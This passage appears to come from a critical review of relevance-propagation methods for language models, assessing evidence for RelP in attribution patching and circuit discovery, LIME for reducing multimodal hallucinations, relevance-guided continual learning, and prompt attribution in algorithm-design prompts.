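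Suppose patching changes the input of a GELU function from 1 to −1. The output falls from 0.84 to −0.16, a change of −1.0. The gradient at 1 is 1.08, so attribution patching predicts a change of −2.17. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, 0.84, so it predicts −1.68. This is closer, but it would be exact only if patching set the input to zero.

Each cell in the table gives the two estimates' correlations with real patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The task is the one about two people and an object, where L is the difference between the two names' logits.

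| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Token vectors on the skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

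Across all eight models, RelP was ahead in every comparison but one of 24, the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. This is good evidence that the scores are right, because the comparisons use a real intervention as the reference and a simpler score with the same number of passes as the control.

However, the match is much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the correlation of 0.622 accounts for only 39% of the variance. Qwen2-0.5B has a similar design and much higher correlations, so size may be the problem, but one large model isn't enough to tell. The tests were also limited to prompts from three sentence templates.

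RelP's rules include the option of holding attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out of their experiments and used ordinary gradients through the attention layers. Their results therefore aren't evidence for it. The improvement comes from their rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates, which they didn't test separately.

### Shortlists for circuits

Researchers also use RelP to search for circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour when all other components are fixed at their average activations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using 300 sentences to choose the components and 100 others to test them. RelP's circuits kept about as much of the model's performance as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps. The researchers didn't include plain attribution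 patching in this comparison, so a score that takes less computation might have done as well.

Recovering half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons, while about 100 features from sparse autoencoders recovered most of it. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that split activations into more interpretable parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that neurons are so much worse than these features. Using a gradient-based method, they found about 100 feed-forward neurons that were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement test.

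*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them by intervention. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and Integrated Gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The shortlist was therefore useful, but it didn't depend on LRP. The result can't show how many important neurons RelP missed, because only shortlisted neurons could enter the circuit.

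The choice of starting prompt can also greatly change a component's score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from the corrupted prompt and patches in activations from the clean one, the reverse of the usual direction in RelP. In the GELU example, starting from −1 gives a ratio of 0.16, so RelP predicts a rise of 0.32 when the actual rise is 1.0.

### Reducing hallucinations by shifting relevance

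Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet try to prevent this by making the model rely more on the image. Before the model generates each token, their method, LIME, computes the AttnLRP relevance of the image and text tokens. It then adjusts the keys and values in every layer, usually in seven gradient steps, so that the image tokens get a larger share of the relevance. A penalty keeps the probabilities of the next token close to their original values, and LIME discards the adjustments after each token.

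LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. When the model described pictures freely, the share of sentences that mentioned an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. LIME also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on one set of questions about audio clips from 56.2% to 63.4%.

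LIME, which uses relevance scores, reached 90.3% on POPE's randomly chosen objects, but it made LLaVA generate text 9.4 times more slowly. MemVR, which doesn't use relevance, reached 88.5% and slowed the model by only 4%.

To check whether the direction of the shift matters, Allouche and Keshet changed which tokens LIME targets, with five gradient steps in each case:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
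|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raised for all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Raised for the tokens that show the object | 92.12% |
| Lowered for the tokens that show the object | 79.82% |

Targeting the object had a larger effect in both directions than targeting the whole picture. This is some evidence that the scores identify what the answer depends on.

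The random control is harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 tokens, and the random set is the same size. A short question adds far fewer text tokens, so most of the random set must be image tokens, yet raising their relevance had almost no effect.

This test also used only questions about objects in the picture, so a change that merely made the model say "yes" more often would have scored well. The main results suggest LIME does more than that. If half of the questions about randomly chosen objects should get a "yes", the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that correct "yes" answers rose from 77% to 85%, while wrong ones fell from 10% to 5%. But the 77% doesn't match the 83.24% that the control test reports for the unadjusted model on such questions.

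None of the experiments use a simpler score, such as attention weights or Gradient × Input, in the same procedure. Some competing methods use attention, but they differ from LIME in other ways, so it isn't clear that the improvement requires LRP.

### Choosing which parameters to protect

When a model learns several tasks in a row, it often gets worse at the earlier ones. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues use relevance to decide which parameters to protect. They train a separate copy of the model on each task and compute an importance between 0 and 1 for every parameter. When the model later learns a new task, they multiply each parameter's gradient by one minus its highest importance for any earlier task, so a parameter whose highest importance is 0.9 gets a tenth of its usual gradient.

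The table gives the average scores over all tasks. Liu and colleagues used the ten tasks of Concept-1K and seven tasks from TRACE. EWC, an older method, estimates how important each parameter is from squared gradients and penalises changes to the important ones. Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, Concept-1K | GPT-2, Concept-1K | Llama 3.2 3B, TRACE |
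|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 13.75 | 5.87 | 36.45 |
| EWC | 13.33 | 0.10 | 22.68 |
| Replay | 13.58 | 7.57 | 33.36 |
| Relevance | 16.35 | 7.92 | 41.99 |

Relevance gave the best average each time, although its lead over replay on GPT-2 was small. According to the paper's text, relevance was best on nine of the ten GPT-2 tasks, but the results show that it was best on six, including a tie.

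The experiments measure how well the application works, but they don't directly test the relevance scores, such as by removing high-scoring parameters to see whether the old task suffers. EWC is the only other importance score in the comparison, and it is a poor control because it uses a penalty instead of scaling the gradients. It also did far worse than no protection on GPT-2, which may mean that the penalty was too strong. A better control would scale the gradients by random numbers or squared gradients. Like relevance scaling, random scaling makes updates smaller, which could reduce forgetting on its own.

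The scores may be unreliable because Liu and colleagues pass relevance straight through the softmax, the variant that produced values up to about 10¹⁵ in Achtibat and colleagues' Everest example. They then take logarithms and divide by the largest value in each matrix. If one parameter had a relevance of 10¹⁵, another in the same matrix with a relevance of 1 would end up with an importance of only 0.02 and get almost no protection. Liu and colleagues don't report whether such extreme values occurred.

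### Finding what matters in a prompt

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* to study prompts that ask a language model to write optimisation algorithms. Each prompt contains a task description, an existing algorithm and an instruction to refine it or invent a new one. For every token of the generated code, they divided each prompt token's absolute relevance by the total over the prompt. They then averaged these shares over the generated code and over the tokens in each part of the prompt.

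They tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on five problems and concluded that the example code and the instruction had the strongest influence. The scores support this for the code, which ranked first or second in every model, but not consistently for the instruction, which scored lower than the task description in three of the six. Some differences are small compared with the variation between prompts. In Qwen 3 8B, for instance, the code scored 1.23 and the task description 1.17 (in thousandths), with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.37.

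A separate experiment supports the claim about code. Huang and colleagues found that the quality of the generated algorithms developed differently depending on which example algorithm the search started from. They then built a search method that regularly gives the model a strong algorithm from earlier benchmarks to refine. Compared with six other methods, it had the best average rank in five of six combinations of model and benchmark.

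That success doesn't test the relevance scores. The new method started from strong algorithms while its competitors started from random search, which could explain much of its advantage. Huang and colleagues also ran this comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 Coder Flash, none of which they had analysed with AttnLRP. A simpler check of the scores would be to remove or replace one part of the prompt at a time and measure how much the generated code changes.
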